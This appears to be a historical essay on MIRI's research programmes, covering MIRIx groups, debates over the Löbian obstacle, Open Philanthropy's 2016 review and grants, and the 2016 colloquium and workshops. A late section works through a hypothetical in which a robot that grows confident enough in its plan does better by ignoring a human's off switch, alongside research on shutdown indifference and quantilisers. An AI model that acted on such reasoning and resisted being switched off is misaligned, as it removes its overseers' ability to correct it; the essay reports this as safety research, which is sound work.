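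Eisenstat concluded that the group most needed to learn first-order logic, because it came up throughout the readings. He offered to lecture on it, which seems sensible. But a new group like this was still far from producing research, because its members had to learn a branch of mathematics before they could judge whether an idea was new.

Three months later, Eisenstat was a guest at the first of MIRI's introductory workshops. The group may have had nothing to do with the invitation, but MIRI had this path from group to workshop in mind when it offered to pay for such meetings. Other groups produced teaching material. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, for example, is a primer for new researchers that grew out of a talk at a MIRIx workshop.

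### A failed proof from Seattle

The Seattle group met within about two months of MIRI's announcement. Its host, Quinn Maurmann, had already published notes on two MIRI papers. In *Notes/blog posts on two recent MIRI papers*, Maurmann described writing them as a way to learn the mathematics and claimed no credit for the ideas. After the meeting, Maurmann tried to prove a new result, a version of Löb's theorem for the probabilistic reasoner of November 2012.

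*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, which Maurmann posted on 10 August 2014, explains how the attempt failed. The proof starts with a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a probability above 0, then 'Santa Claus exists' has probability 1".

1. Suppose the reasoner gives L a positive probability. By the reflection principle, it is certain that it does.
2. From L and this certainty, it follows that "Santa Claus exists" has probability 1. So the reasoner gives this conclusion a positive probability.
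3. By the converse of the reflection principle, a reasoner that gives such a claim any positive probability is right about it. So it really does give "Santa Claus exists" probability 1.

We have shown that if L has a probability above 0, "Santa Claus exists" has probability 1. This is what L states, so L is true of the reasoner. At this point in the proof of Löb's theorem, the system proves that L is provable, and then proves that Santa Claus exists.

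The probabilistic reasoner can't do this. L is equivalent to "either L has probability exactly 0, or 'Santa Claus exists' has probability exactly 1", and the reflection principle never makes the reasoner certain of exact values. If it has any doubt about Santa Claus, it gives L probability 0, although L is true. Replacing 0 and 1 with nearby numbers doesn't help, because step 1 works only if the first half of L uses "above", and the missing last step would need "at least" there.

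Maurmann found this failure confusing for a long time, but obvious in retrospect. There is also a quick reason to expect it. The converse of the reflection principle lets the reasoner trust its own judgements about ranges that include their endpoints. If a full version of Löb's theorem held as well, the reasoner would have to believe everything, and the four participants in the November workshop had already proved that the reasoner doesn't. The essay left open what probability a sentence like "this sentence is probably true" should get. But in about a year Maurmann had gone from taking notes on the paper to testing its limits, which is good progress for someone outside the institute.

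The group doesn't seem to have met continuously. In March 2019, MIRI reported that it was restarting, with Pasha Kamyshev as its contact.

### Canberra and the academics

A group in Canberra produced a peer-reviewed paper, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015). Everitt, Leike and Hutter acknowledged that their work started at a MIRIxCanberra workshop. They asked how an agent should plan a series of actions when it is part of the world it acts on. In most AI theory, an agent and its environment affect each other only through actions and observations, but a real agent's choices may also reveal something about the world, for instance because the same hidden cause affects both.

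Philosophers disagree about how to evaluate an action. Evidential decision theory uses what we should expect after learning that the agent took the action, while causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. Everitt and colleagues found two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory to a series of actions, but only one way to extend causal decision theory.

Suppose a hidden illness makes people get up late and skip breakfast. You are deciding whether to get up early, and you plan to eat breakfast if you do. An evidential reasoner could treat either getting up early alone or the whole plan as evidence that you are healthy. These give different estimates of how likely you are to have the illness, so they can lead to different choices. A causal reasoner doesn't have to choose between them, because neither getting up early nor eating breakfast changes whether you already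 have the illness.

The paper by Everitt and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of a 2015 conference on algorithmic decision theory, so it had stronger outside review than most results from MIRI's own workshops. It doesn't seem to have had much influence. Scopus, an index of academic publications, lists six citations. Tom Everitt linked to the paper on MIRI's forum in October 2015, but the post has no comments.

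The Canberra group had advantages that few groups of friends have. An Australian Research Council grant paid for part of the work, and the authors already wrote papers as part of their jobs. Everitt, the group's contact, later went into AI safety research as a research scientist at DeepMind, without joining MIRI.

In Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute hosted a MIRIx workshop for people who already studied the risks of AI. FHI named eight participants, including its director Nick Bostrom, the philosopher Toby Ord, Christiano, and Katja Grace of MIRI. They discussed what should be on the technical agenda for AI safety and came up with research ideas and comments on existing topics. The announcement doesn't describe any of these ideas or comments, so it is impossible to trace what became of them.

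For some other groups, we know more about the organisers than about the meetings. Vanessa Kosoy, one of two contacts for Tel Aviv, now leads research at the organisation CORAL, according to MATS's *Vanessa Kosoy*. Tomáš Gavenčiak, the contact for Prague, was still writing about AI safety in 2026 and helped publicise that year's Human-Aligned AI Summer School, the sixth, which *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* announced for July in Prague. Both careers fit MIRI's hope of drawing researchers into the field. But people who volunteer to run such a group are probably interested already, so their later careers are weak evidence of what the groups did for them.

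The same caution applies to Irvine, California, where Daniel Herrmann was starting a group in 2019. Two years later, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild published *Cartesian Frames* (2021) with MIRI's support. *Cartesian Frames* represents an agent as a table, with a row for each choice the agent could make, a column for each way its environment could be, and the resulting world in each cell. Herrmann was working in a university department of logic and philosophy of science, and he might have met Garrabrant without MIRIx.

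### The Field Guide

By March 2019, when MIRI published its *Alignment Research Field Guide* for MIRIx groups, it had several years of experience of what made research groups succeed or fail. The guide illustrated the purpose of local groups with an iron cube a metre wide, weighing about 16,000 pounds. In theory, about 150 people could lift it, but only about ten can fit around it. MIRI thought that alignment had a similar problem and that local groups would let more people work on it. MIRI did not want to decide for everyone else how to think about the subject.

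The guide's main advice is to stop treating research as a period of study followed by a contribution. There is always more to read, and beginners can't tell in advance how much of it they need. MIRI suggested that they begin with whatever confuses them:

1. Write down questions about things you don't know how to do. If you have none, assume you can solve the whole problem and explain your solution until you get stuck.
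2. Choose the question that interests you most, even if it doesn't seem the most important.
3. Write down what you think you know about it, including things that may be wrong, and make your claims more precise until each is definitely true or false.
4. Look for the simplest case that still confuses you, and go back to papers and proofs when you need them.
5. If you reach a clear mathematical result, or even a clear question, write it up properly.

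MIRI said that it made much of its own progress this way. It recommended that groups spend fewer than half of their meetings on existing material, and ideally fewer than a third. It also recommended that members ask "What are my questions in this field?" rather than what the field's open questions are.

This advice suits people like Garrabrant, who had his own question about probabilities before he knew of anyone else working on it. Someone who doesn't yet know logic would find it harder to follow. The Waterloo group spent its meeting on existing texts, but it came away with a conjecture and a better idea of what it needed to learn. A group that began with its own questions might have enjoyed the day more but spent it rediscovering something from a textbook. MIRI would probably have accepted that, since it wanted people to practise independent thought from the beginning.

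Much of the guide is about running meetings. MIRI recommended that a founder first try doing research with one or two others, then invite three to six new people to a larger meeting, where the group would elect a president. People could list their questions on a whiteboard, split up to discuss them for 45 minutes, and then report back. MIRI also thought most groups spent too little on food. It told them to ask what a 15 per cent improvement in the group's thinking, mood and satisfaction would be worth, and to consider spending that much at MIRI's expense.

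MIRI found that two people should do most of the talking at any one time in a discussion. One tries to explain an idea, and the other tries to understand it by restating it, drawing diagrams or writing it in formal notation. The listener should hold back criticism until the idea is clear, and then look for flaws in it. Everyone else should speak only occasionally, mainly when the two seem to misunderstand each other.

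The guide is stricter about membership. Anyone might be welcome at a meeting, but the guide recommends letting a few people decide who becomes a full member, without having to justify their decisions. Groups should add people one or two at a time and gradually give them more responsibility, such as a short talk at their third meeting and the agenda at about their fifth. University groups should prepare younger students to take over when the older ones graduate. This preparation was important because a group that depends on one organiser can disappear when that person moves away.

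One reader called the guide a great tutorial but thought its framing hid how useful it could be to other intellectual communities. Another said they had read nothing better on finding new ideas together. Neither had compared groups that followed the advice with groups that didn't. The guide also came out nearly five years after the programme began, so it can't explain how the early groups turned out.

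### The last list and the closure

MIRI's last list of MIRIx groups has 15 names, including Los Angeles, Cambridge in both England and the United States, Kagoshima in Japan, and Zagreb. It leaves out the groups in Waterloo and Irvine, so at least 17 have existed. A listed group was not necessarily active. In 2019 the organisers of the Vancouver group, one of the 15, were still looking for more people to come to their events.

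MIRI closed the programme in 2024 but gave no reason on the programme's page. Two of MIRI's three reasons for paying for it had already weakened. Its list of research workshops ends in 2018, so it had fewer events to invite people to. It was also hiring less, according to a June 2022 note in Longterm Wiki's copy of its research guide, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence*. The same note recommended the Field Guide as the place to start, so by then the advice for MIRIx groups was also being offered to anyone interested in alignment.

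### Why Los Angeles and not the others?

The Los Angeles group stood out because two able members, Garrabrant and Demski, were already stuck on the same problem. Each had worked out a method for assigning probabilities to logical statements before they started the group. Waterloo's members read Demski's paper, while Garrabrant could argue about it with him every time they met. Ability alone can't explain the difference, since the groups in Canberra and Oxford included established researchers, and Waterloo's organiser, Eisenstat, soon proved very able.

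Contact with MIRI may also have helped, since Garrabrant proposed the Benford test soon after a visit there. But Soares commented on the Canberra paper and a MIRI researcher took part in the Oxford workshop, and neither led to a comparable result. MIRI was more likely to spend time with people whose work already looked promising, so a group's success may have partly caused its close contact with MIRI.

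Money for researchers' time seems more important. MIRIx paid for food and other expenses, which is enough to hold a meeting but not to let someone spend six months on a proof. The Canberra authors had a research grant, and Garrabrant's salary helps to explain how the Benford test led to logical induction, though not why the Los Angeles group had something worth funding.

Luck is also hard to rule out. If the 15 groups on MIRI's last list had not differed, and each had a one in twenty chance of producing a major result, the chance that at least one would do so would have been 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. Nothing distinctive about the successful group would then explain its result. The one in twenty is only an illustration, but a single success among so few groups is compatible with many different chances.

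The match between Garrabrant and Demski still seems the best explanation, because we can follow its effects from their first conversation to the Benford test. For most of the other groups, we can't say how often they met. MIRI's page gives names and contacts but no attendance, costs or results, and we can describe the Waterloo meeting easily only because Eisenstat wrote an email about it that night. A group that met every week for two years and persuaded a student to change subject might have left no record.

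## How outside researchers judged the results

After the September 2013 workshop, Muehlhauser argued on LessWrong that theoretical discovery is "fairly inefficient", which would mean that a small institute outside the universities could hope to find important results that everyone else had missed. He was comparing research to a financial market. In an efficient market, amateurs can't expect to find an underpriced share, because professionals would already have bought it.

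Muehlhauser thought easy discoveries were still possible, because usable ideas often lie idle for decades. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1959 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", but Muehlhauser knew of no professional philosopher who had analysed the idea before 2010. He also cited the November 2012 workshop's probabilistic logic, which built on mathematics from the 1940s. He expected easy discoveries where new tools had just appeared, or where only people with unusual views cared about the answer. Decision theory puzzled him because philosophers can make their names in it, yet the September workshop had found plenty left to do.

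Steinhardt disagreed, saying that someone else had already explored almost every promising idea he had ever had. He usually made progress only when a problem needed several uncommon tools at once. One of his robotics papers combined three such tools. Another researcher had published something similar, but it didn't work for systems of practical size, probably because it lacked the third tool. He guessed that in machine learning, people used up most of the easy applications of a new tool within five years.

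He had a less flattering explanation for MIRI's discoveries, which was that MIRI could easily prove new things about the decision theory of modal agents because it had invented the theory and nobody else used it. He compared this to how he had amused himself as a schoolboy by making up mathematical objects and studying their properties. He also thought MIRI had oversold the probabilistic logic.

Christiano, who had brought the central idea for that logic, agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated its significance. He called his own work "plausibly but not obviously" a significant contribution. Muehlhauser replied that he cited the result as one of the best from the early workshops and did not claim to know whether it was a breakthrough in logic. Steinhardt searched briefly for other examples of overselling, found none, and said he might have been wrong about that.

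Leitgeb and Demski had both come close to the probabilistic logic before 2012, which fits Steinhardt's view, but neither had finished it, which fits Muehlhauser's. Christiano accepted that modal agents were a toy problem, where quick progress was to be expected. Steinhardt was right that a new theorem is easy to produce if you also choose the definitions. But MIRI had not invented program equilibrium, and researchers outside the workshops later found other ways to get the same cooperation, so the problem did interest other people.

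### Would a real AI run into Löb's theorem?

Steinhardt's more serious objection was to the Löbian obstacle. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without solving it. Computer scientists also routinely prove facts about programs, even though, by Rice's theorem, no method can settle such questions for every program. He described one technique that we can apply to the program controlling a pressure tank. We divide the tank's possible states into low, normal and dangerous pressure, and draw an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. If no path of arrows reaches the dangerous group, the program is safe. An AI could restrict itself to modifications it can check in this way, or require a proof of safety with every modification.

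Fallenstein answered that MIRI's problem began with requiring a proof. MIRI did not dispute that we can analyse many programs despite Rice's theorem. The problem arises in long chains of successor AIs. Nobody today can check the design of the millionth AI in such a chain, so we could trust it only because every AI before it had required a proof of safety. The Löbian obstacle keeps the first AI from using the same argument.

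Another commenter imagined a robot that bakes cakes next to a button that kills a puppy, with a safety module that vetoes any action that might press the button. The commenter asked whether the module would have to refuse if the robot proposed to replace a slow sorting routine in its own code with a faster one. It seemingly would not, because one can check a sorting routine against a short description of what sorting is. But Fallenstein had in mind a successor that makes better plans than we can follow, and no such description exists for that.

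Fallenstein also asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain trying to become superintelligent by making billions of small changes to itself. With ordinary careful reasoning, each change might carry a one-in-a-million risk of corrupting its values. If the risks are independent, the emulation has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million changes and practically none of getting through a billion. Fallenstein knew of no way except formal proof to be confident enough that each change was safe. Steinhardt thought there was probably some other kind of reasoning, closer to how people think, that would be safe enough and not subject to Löb's theorem.

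Fallenstein made the stronger argument about logic, since the examples from program analysis did not address the problem of self-trust. But Steinhardt's main complaint was that MIRI had no concrete example of a realistic system that would face this problem. Fallenstein could offer only formal toy models, because nobody could write down a general AI of any kind. That was a good reason for lacking a realistic example, but MIRI still had no evidence that real systems would depend on proofs at all.

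One reader was harsher, concluding that MIRI was probably mistaken about the obstacle because experts in AI and automated proof had mostly ignored it or denied that it was important. Someone from MIRI replied that MIRI had not tried very hard to tell them and had published nothing on the subject in a journal or conference. It didn't expect much interest because it thought strongly self-modifying systems were at least 15 years away. MIRI had also offered $20,000 to a philosopher, whose work the *Philosopher's Annual* had twice selected, to write up its decision theory for other philosophers, but the job proved too much work. A computer systems specialist suggested waiting a decade or two before judging MIRI's influence, because formal verification had taken that long to become a normal tool.

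### How Open Philanthropy tested the work

Funders can't wait that long. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that was considering its first major grant to MIRI, asked it for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months. MIRI sent five:

- a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a proof assistant that reasons about its own proofs;
- Vanessa Kosoy's unfinished draft on "optimal predictors", a way of approximating answers that are too hard to compute;
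- the paper on inductive coherence, Garrabrant's intermediate goal from 2015;
- a paper by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor on making predictions when the answers arrive late;
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and presented in person.

The technical advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and another machine learning researcher, Chris Olah. Two of them read each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. Each paper got two external reviewers except the one by Fallenstein and Kumar, which got one because Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone qualified to judge it. Daniel Dewey, who ran much of the review, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and everyone except the external reviewers then met for a day.

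Some of these judges had dealt with MIRI before, so the external reviewers gave a more independent judgment. Christiano, Steinhardt and Dewey had attended the April 2013 workshop, and Amodei and Karnofsky had questioned MIRI's strategy that October. This probably made them better informed than most critics, but their doubts were not new.

Open Philanthropy also left the best-known work from the early workshops out of the sample. It wanted to see what newer staff could do, since its money would pay for more of them, and to avoid asking Christiano to judge his own collaborations. Readers can therefore infer little from its verdict about the work on probabilistic logic or on proof-based cooperation between programs.

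Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the reviews of the published papers. The external reviewers had to say whether the arguments were sound, what was new, and how long someone else would need to get similar results. The advisers had to say whether each paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how promising it was compared with other approaches. A paper could therefore do well on its mathematics and badly on its purpose, as the best one did.

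### A proof system inside itself

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar brought one of the ideas from the April 2013 workshop to a peer-reviewed conference on theorem proving. Kumar worked at Cambridge's Computer Laboratory and was also a MIRI research associate. HOL, short for higher-order logic, is a family of proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted HOL to infer "φ" from "φ has a proof".

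Löb's theorem forbids this step if both sides use exactly the same system. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore gave the outer system an extra assumption, that there is an "inaccessible cardinal". This is an infinity so large that the sets below it satisfy all the usual axioms of set theory by themselves. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Inside HOL, define a copy of HOL as a mathematical object, with its sentences, its rules of proof and its models. Kumar and other colleagues had already shown that anything this inner HOL proves is true in all its models.
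2. Use the inaccessible cardinal to construct a model of inner HOL.
3. For a given sentence φ, have a program produce a proof that φ holds in this model exactly when φ itself holds.
4. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the model by step 1, and so φ holds by step 3.

The inner system lacks the extra assumption, so the outer one is only trusting something weaker than itself. One can repeat the trick by assuming more such cardinals, since a system that assumes n + 1 of them can trust one that assumes n. Each generation is still weaker than the last, so Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented model polymorphism, a later form of Fallenstein's April 2013 trick of leaving the number unspecified.

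The external reviewer was impressed and knew of no earlier general-purpose proof system that could reason about proofs about proofs to any chosen depth. About 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately, and they would probably have needed less than a year of full-time work. The connection to self-updating software and the working implementation were new, but the basic trick was not, since Bruno Barras had used inaccessible cardinals in a similar way for the proof assistant Coq. The reviewer also found the paper "exceptionally well-written".

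Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on any self-updating program. They also seemed not to have built a proof checker that could run inside HOL, which such a program would need. The reviewer recommended a case study that ordinary software developers could appreciate.

The advisers who read the paper liked it too. One considered it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. The other praised its example of an operating system that can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a particular file. Neither expected the problem to matter much for real AI. They thought future systems would probably rely on rules of thumb and learned judgement, and use logic only where it helped. Even if someone did build an AI around a theorem prover, they thought there might be easier solutions, such as adding enough assumptions for a million generations of successors, or letting the AI improve separate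 components as long as each still met some modest requirement. One rated the paper about as promising as other safety research, and the other rated it less promising.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that the case study was missing. Kumar was working on one with money from the Future of Life Institute, but HOL itself needed development and progress was slow. Soares said MIRI wanted to encourage people who verify software to make tools for programs that change themselves, and did not intend to build AI out of theorem provers.

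Soares was less willing to accept the easier solutions. MIRI had tried the modular approach and found it didn't help. A large finite number of generations would remove the symptom, but MIRI was studying the symptom to learn why the best existing models of reasoning can't handle self-reference. He also argued that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, the rule probably won't work well either. This is reasonable if the rule really does approximate such a method, but Soares accepted that people more or less trust their own reasoning, and nobody has shown that they do it by approximating a formal proof.

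### Gaps in a proof

The correctness of the HOL paper was hardly in dispute, because the proof assistant checks the theorems that the method produces. The theorems on inductive coherence also seemed correct to one reviewer. The paper on late answers fared worse in review.

The paper is about forecasting the results of long calculations. Suppose the questions come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A single coin toss determines every answer in a batch, and the forecaster learns the result only when the batch is over. The right forecast is always 50 per cent. But after a batch of 1,000 heads, someone who always says "heads" has been right at least 1,000 times out of 1,111. A method that relies on whichever forecaster has the best record will go into the next 10,000 questions nearly certain of heads, and half the time it will get them all wrong.

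The paper's method compares forecasters only on questions spaced far enough apart that each answer arrives before the method counts the next question. If one of the available forecasters is the best possible, the method's predictions eventually approach that forecaster's.

An external reviewer found several gaps in the proof. One step used a bound on the chance that a score exceeds a number fixed in advance, but the proof let that number depend on the random outcomes. The bound then fails, because anyone who sees the score first can always pick a number below it. The reviewer could not confirm the main theorem but suspected it could be repaired with considerable effort. The other external reviewer also found some of the argument too loose to check.

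Soares had said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect. He admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications. The reviewer also made a mistake. He or she asked why the paper ignored a standard method that weights forecasters by their past success, but the paper used its coin example to show how such methods fail. Both sides gained from the exchange, and MIRI would have gained sooner if it had consulted a specialist before putting the paper online.

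### New results that anyone could have found

The two reviewers disagreed widely about how difficult this paper's results were to derive. One thought any competent graduate student could get the main results in "a day or two". The other thought a postdoc or junior professor with the right background would need a couple of weeks, and another month or two to write up a correct proof. Both agreed that nobody had published the results before.

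This is close to what Steinhardt said in 2013. Specialists had written many papers on learning from delayed answers but had little reason to study delays that grow without limit, so even simple observations about such delays could be new. MIRI's researchers had also missed some of those papers and misdescribed another. Soares conceded that they were not "natives to this subfield" and that the algorithm was fairly easy to come up with.

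One reviewer of the paper on inductive coherence, who had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers, thought MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer found the general area exciting, but not their particular problems. Soares thought the problems' poor fit with established methods was a reason to work on them, because MIRI expected to achieve more on such questions. He thought its most interesting results came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". Muehlhauser had made the same argument, which explains why MIRI might find new results easily but doesn't show that those results are worth finding.

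Soares had more specific evidence that the papers on inductive coherence and late answers were valuable, because the attempt to combine them had led to logical induction. The external reviewers had not seen that later result, so they could not take it into account.

Before the reviews, Open Philanthropy saw excerpts from an email conversation in which Yudkowsky argued to Soares that difficulty was a poor measure of such work. He wrote that a technique someone could use in a safe AI would probably have a core simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think it obvious. He saw difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". His example of real progress was Armstrong's proposal for making an AI indifferent to being switched off. The proposal didn't work, but it replaced a joke about how dangerous it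 might be to hold the switch with a definite problem.

Simple ideas can be very valuable, but most are not, so reviewers who find a result easy still need another reason to think it is valuable.

Soares had also given Open Philanthropy percentage odds for how the external reviewers would rate each paper. The last column gives the main reactions.

| Paper | Bad | Indifferent | Good | What reviewers thought |
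|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in HOL | 25 | 65 | 10 | Technically impressive |
| Optimal predictors | 40 | 35 | 25 | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence | 20 | 60 | 20 | Seems correct, not very interesting |
| Late answers | 35 | 57 | 8 | Adds little, with gaps in the proof |

He was right to expect little enthusiasm overall, but he gave the HOL paper only a 10 per cent chance of the good review it got. One review is weak evidence, but it suggests that MIRI underestimated how well specialists would receive work that used their own tools and addressed a problem they recognised.

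### Does it help make AI safe?

Reviewers worried about the practical usefulness of inductive coherence, because the property concerns a reasoner's long-run probabilities. One adviser pointed out that a system could have this property and still be certain of a falsehood when it had to act, as long as more computing time would eventually correct it. An external reviewer noted that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially. A quantity that grows this way, such as 2^(2^n), already has 309 digits at n = 10.

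To Soares, "doubly exponential" mostly meant "computable". He considered that progress because the existing ideal theories of learning from experience can't run on any computer, and he was not looking for a practical algorithm. A reviewer of the paper on late answers had anticipated this reply and thought it was nearly self-defeating. The question arises because reasoners lack computing power, so a solution that needs unlimited computing power seems to miss the point. Soares's answer is a fair defence of a first step, but the objection would apply again if the later steps never became practical.

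The adviser preferred to study systems that people already used. For example, a program trained by Q-learning estimates how good each available action is and uses the highest estimate. If several actions are equally good, the highest estimate is probably too high by chance, so the program overestimates how well it can do. Researchers had recently corrected this with a method called double Q-learning, which also improved performance. The adviser considered this a good example of research on faulty reasoning. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but thought machine learning researchers would do it without MIRI's help.

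Another adviser was more sympathetic to work on logical uncertainty. In principle, an AI can avoid many errors by considering a range of hypotheses so wide that it probably includes the truth. The AI then can't work through them all, and a theory of limited reasoning might help. But this adviser thought we would probably get the range wrong anyway, and preferred to build systems that stay safe when that happens.

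Soares thought that two disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI and the advisers. He was more pessimistic than they were about making a very capable AI safe without understanding the principles of its reasoning, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first. Better proofs from MIRI would not have settled either disagreement, because neither was about logic. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

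### Half a million dollars, despite strong reservations

The advisers compared everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The review covered only five results, not all of MIRI's work, but MIRI had chosen them as among its best. The advisers emphasised the lack of a supervisor because they thought a supervised student would produce substantially more. A supervisor could have pointed out the missing literature and asked why a problem mattered before anyone spent months on it. For much the same reason, Muehlhauser had concluded in 2013 that the workshops needed more experienced guests.

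Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, with much less confidence, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI, compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire another four to six full-time researchers.

Open Philanthropy instead gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal, partly because it doubted its own verdict. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. MIRI also increased the number of people working on AI safety and approached the subject differently from almost everyone else, which seemed useful in a small field. It had begun a second research programme closer to machine learning. Part of the grant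 recognised MIRI's earlier contributions, since it had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, and part compensated its senior staff for their time.

Open Philanthropy thought one could defend giving MIRI any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It believed MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject. It also thought MIRI had too little contact with universities and almost no practical experience of machine learning. It expected to stop funding MIRI within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

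MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked the time to understand its reasons. This makes the bad reviews weaker evidence against the work, but it also left a funder with no obvious way to tell whether the work was good. The grant was still the largest MIRI had ever received, and MIRI expected to double its research team again with the help of other donors (MIRI, 2016).

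### One very positive review

MIRI published logical induction a few days after announcing the grant. In the discussion *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, a sceptical commenter noted that the people blogging about the result were former staff or already close to MIRI. The commenter doubted that promises of future approval could justify an organisation spending $2 million a year, and bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds on Open Philanthropy's next review.

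In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Its main reason, given in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), was a very positive review of logical induction. The unnamed reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by other machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more grants in the field by then, so a large grant to MIRI no longer looked like such a strong endorsement.

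The review did not settle whether the work would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing the views and arguments of most of its advisers. It had become more confident only that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Praise from one person is reasonable evidence for that, especially when the person knew the field well and had no need to be polite. It would be poor evidence that the research was likely to succeed, because a funder that keeps asking able people will eventually find one who is enthusiastic.

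The new grant covered about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), any further increase would depend partly on MIRI finding enough other funding to keep Open Philanthropy's share at or below half. Open Philanthropy (2019) added about $2.65 million over two years and gave another $7.7 million in 2020. Together with the first two grants, these brought its general support for MIRI to about $14.6 million.

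## What changed after 2016, and what lasted

In 2016, the year of Open Philanthropy's review, MIRI tried to meet more of the senior researchers who had been missing from its workshops. In May and June, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran a 22-day colloquium on "robust and beneficial AI" at MIRI's Berkeley office. The organisers counted more than 50 attendees from 25 institutions, with about 15 there on an average day. The programme included 17 talks and four short workshops, on transparency, robustness, specifying an AI's goals, and agents that affect one another.

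The colloquium opened with a talk by Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the best-known AI textbook. Other speakers included Tom Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, the presidents of two of the field's main professional bodies. Many guests presented their own research, which had little to do with Löb's theorem. Dietterich's colleague Alan Fern, for example, discussed how a program could recognise that it has encountered something its designers never modelled.

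### Switches, proofs and test environments

Russell's talk and a related one by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, also of Berkeley, attracted a lot of interest. Russell described a game in which a human and a robot share a payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot has to infer this from what the human does.

Participants also discussed whether this kind of uncertainty could give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of gaining its user 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing 10. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. But if the user knows which case is true and can stop the robot, waiting for the user's decision is worth 6 on average, because the plan goes ahead only if it is good. MIRI's researchers had tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it had no reason to resist the switch,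 whereas the robot in this example has a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

That reason gets weaker as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 points and waiting is worth 9.9. The robot then does better by ignoring the switch if the user makes the wrong decision more than one time in a hundred.

Another discussion was about whether complexity theory could help people understand a very powerful AI. In an interactive proof, someone with little computing power questions a much more powerful party that may be lying. For example, a colour-blind person can test someone's claim that two balls have different colours by hiding the balls, either swapping them or not, and asking whether they were swapped. Someone who can't see a difference has to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts.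 The hope was that an AI could justify complicated beliefs to people in a similar way.

The most tangible product was a set of software environments that illustrated safety problems, such as whether a program lets people interrupt it. Several participants built them for the Gym, OpenAI's public collection of tasks for testing learning programs. Jan Leike and Tom Everitt led work on games like Russell's. Others returned to logical counterfactuals and reported new insights, but the Future of Humanity Institute did not name any paper that had begun at the colloquium.

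Attendees liked the event but thought more structure would have improved it, and the organisers planned a shorter schedule and a narrower agenda for any future one. MIRI had reached much the same conclusion after its three-week workshop in April 2013.

### Three workshops on machine learning

MIRI followed the colloquium with three-day workshops in August, October and December 2016 on long-term safety problems that researchers could study in existing machine learning systems. Eleven people came to the first, including Krakovna, Kramár and Hadfield-Menell, and eight of the eleven were from outside MIRI. Only three outsiders came in October, and five came in December. MIRI was therefore reaching fewer new people than it had with its introductory workshops in 2015.

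Goodhart's law, which came up at two of the workshops, states that a measure stops being a good guide once someone tries hard to maximise it. Suppose a program can choose among 10,000 plans, and the highest-scoring plan is a disaster that the score doesn't penalise. A program that maximises the score always chooses that plan. A "quantiliser", an idea of MIRI's Jessica Taylor, picks at random from the best-scoring 1 per cent of plans, so it chooses the disaster only one time in a hundred.

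Participants at the December workshop compared the quantiliser with regularisation, a standard technique that in this setting would take points off a plan for being unusual. One important difference is that a high enough score can outweigh any fixed penalty, whereas the quantiliser's risk stays the same however high a disaster scores.

Participants in October and December also worked on "conservative concepts". If we show a program a thousand chairs and ask it to make another, it should make an ordinary chair, not a strange object that happens to fit its definition of a chair.

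MIRI listed only topics for these three workshops, not forum posts about the projects begun there, so publications are hard to trace back to the workshops.

MIRI also continued its work on logic. In April 2016, eight people, including Ramana Kumar, met to study programs that reason about themselves. In November, 13 people, most of them veterans, worked on agent foundations for three days. Among other topics, they studied how predicting a human differs from predicting Christiano's "HCH", in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in the same way.

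### How the series ended

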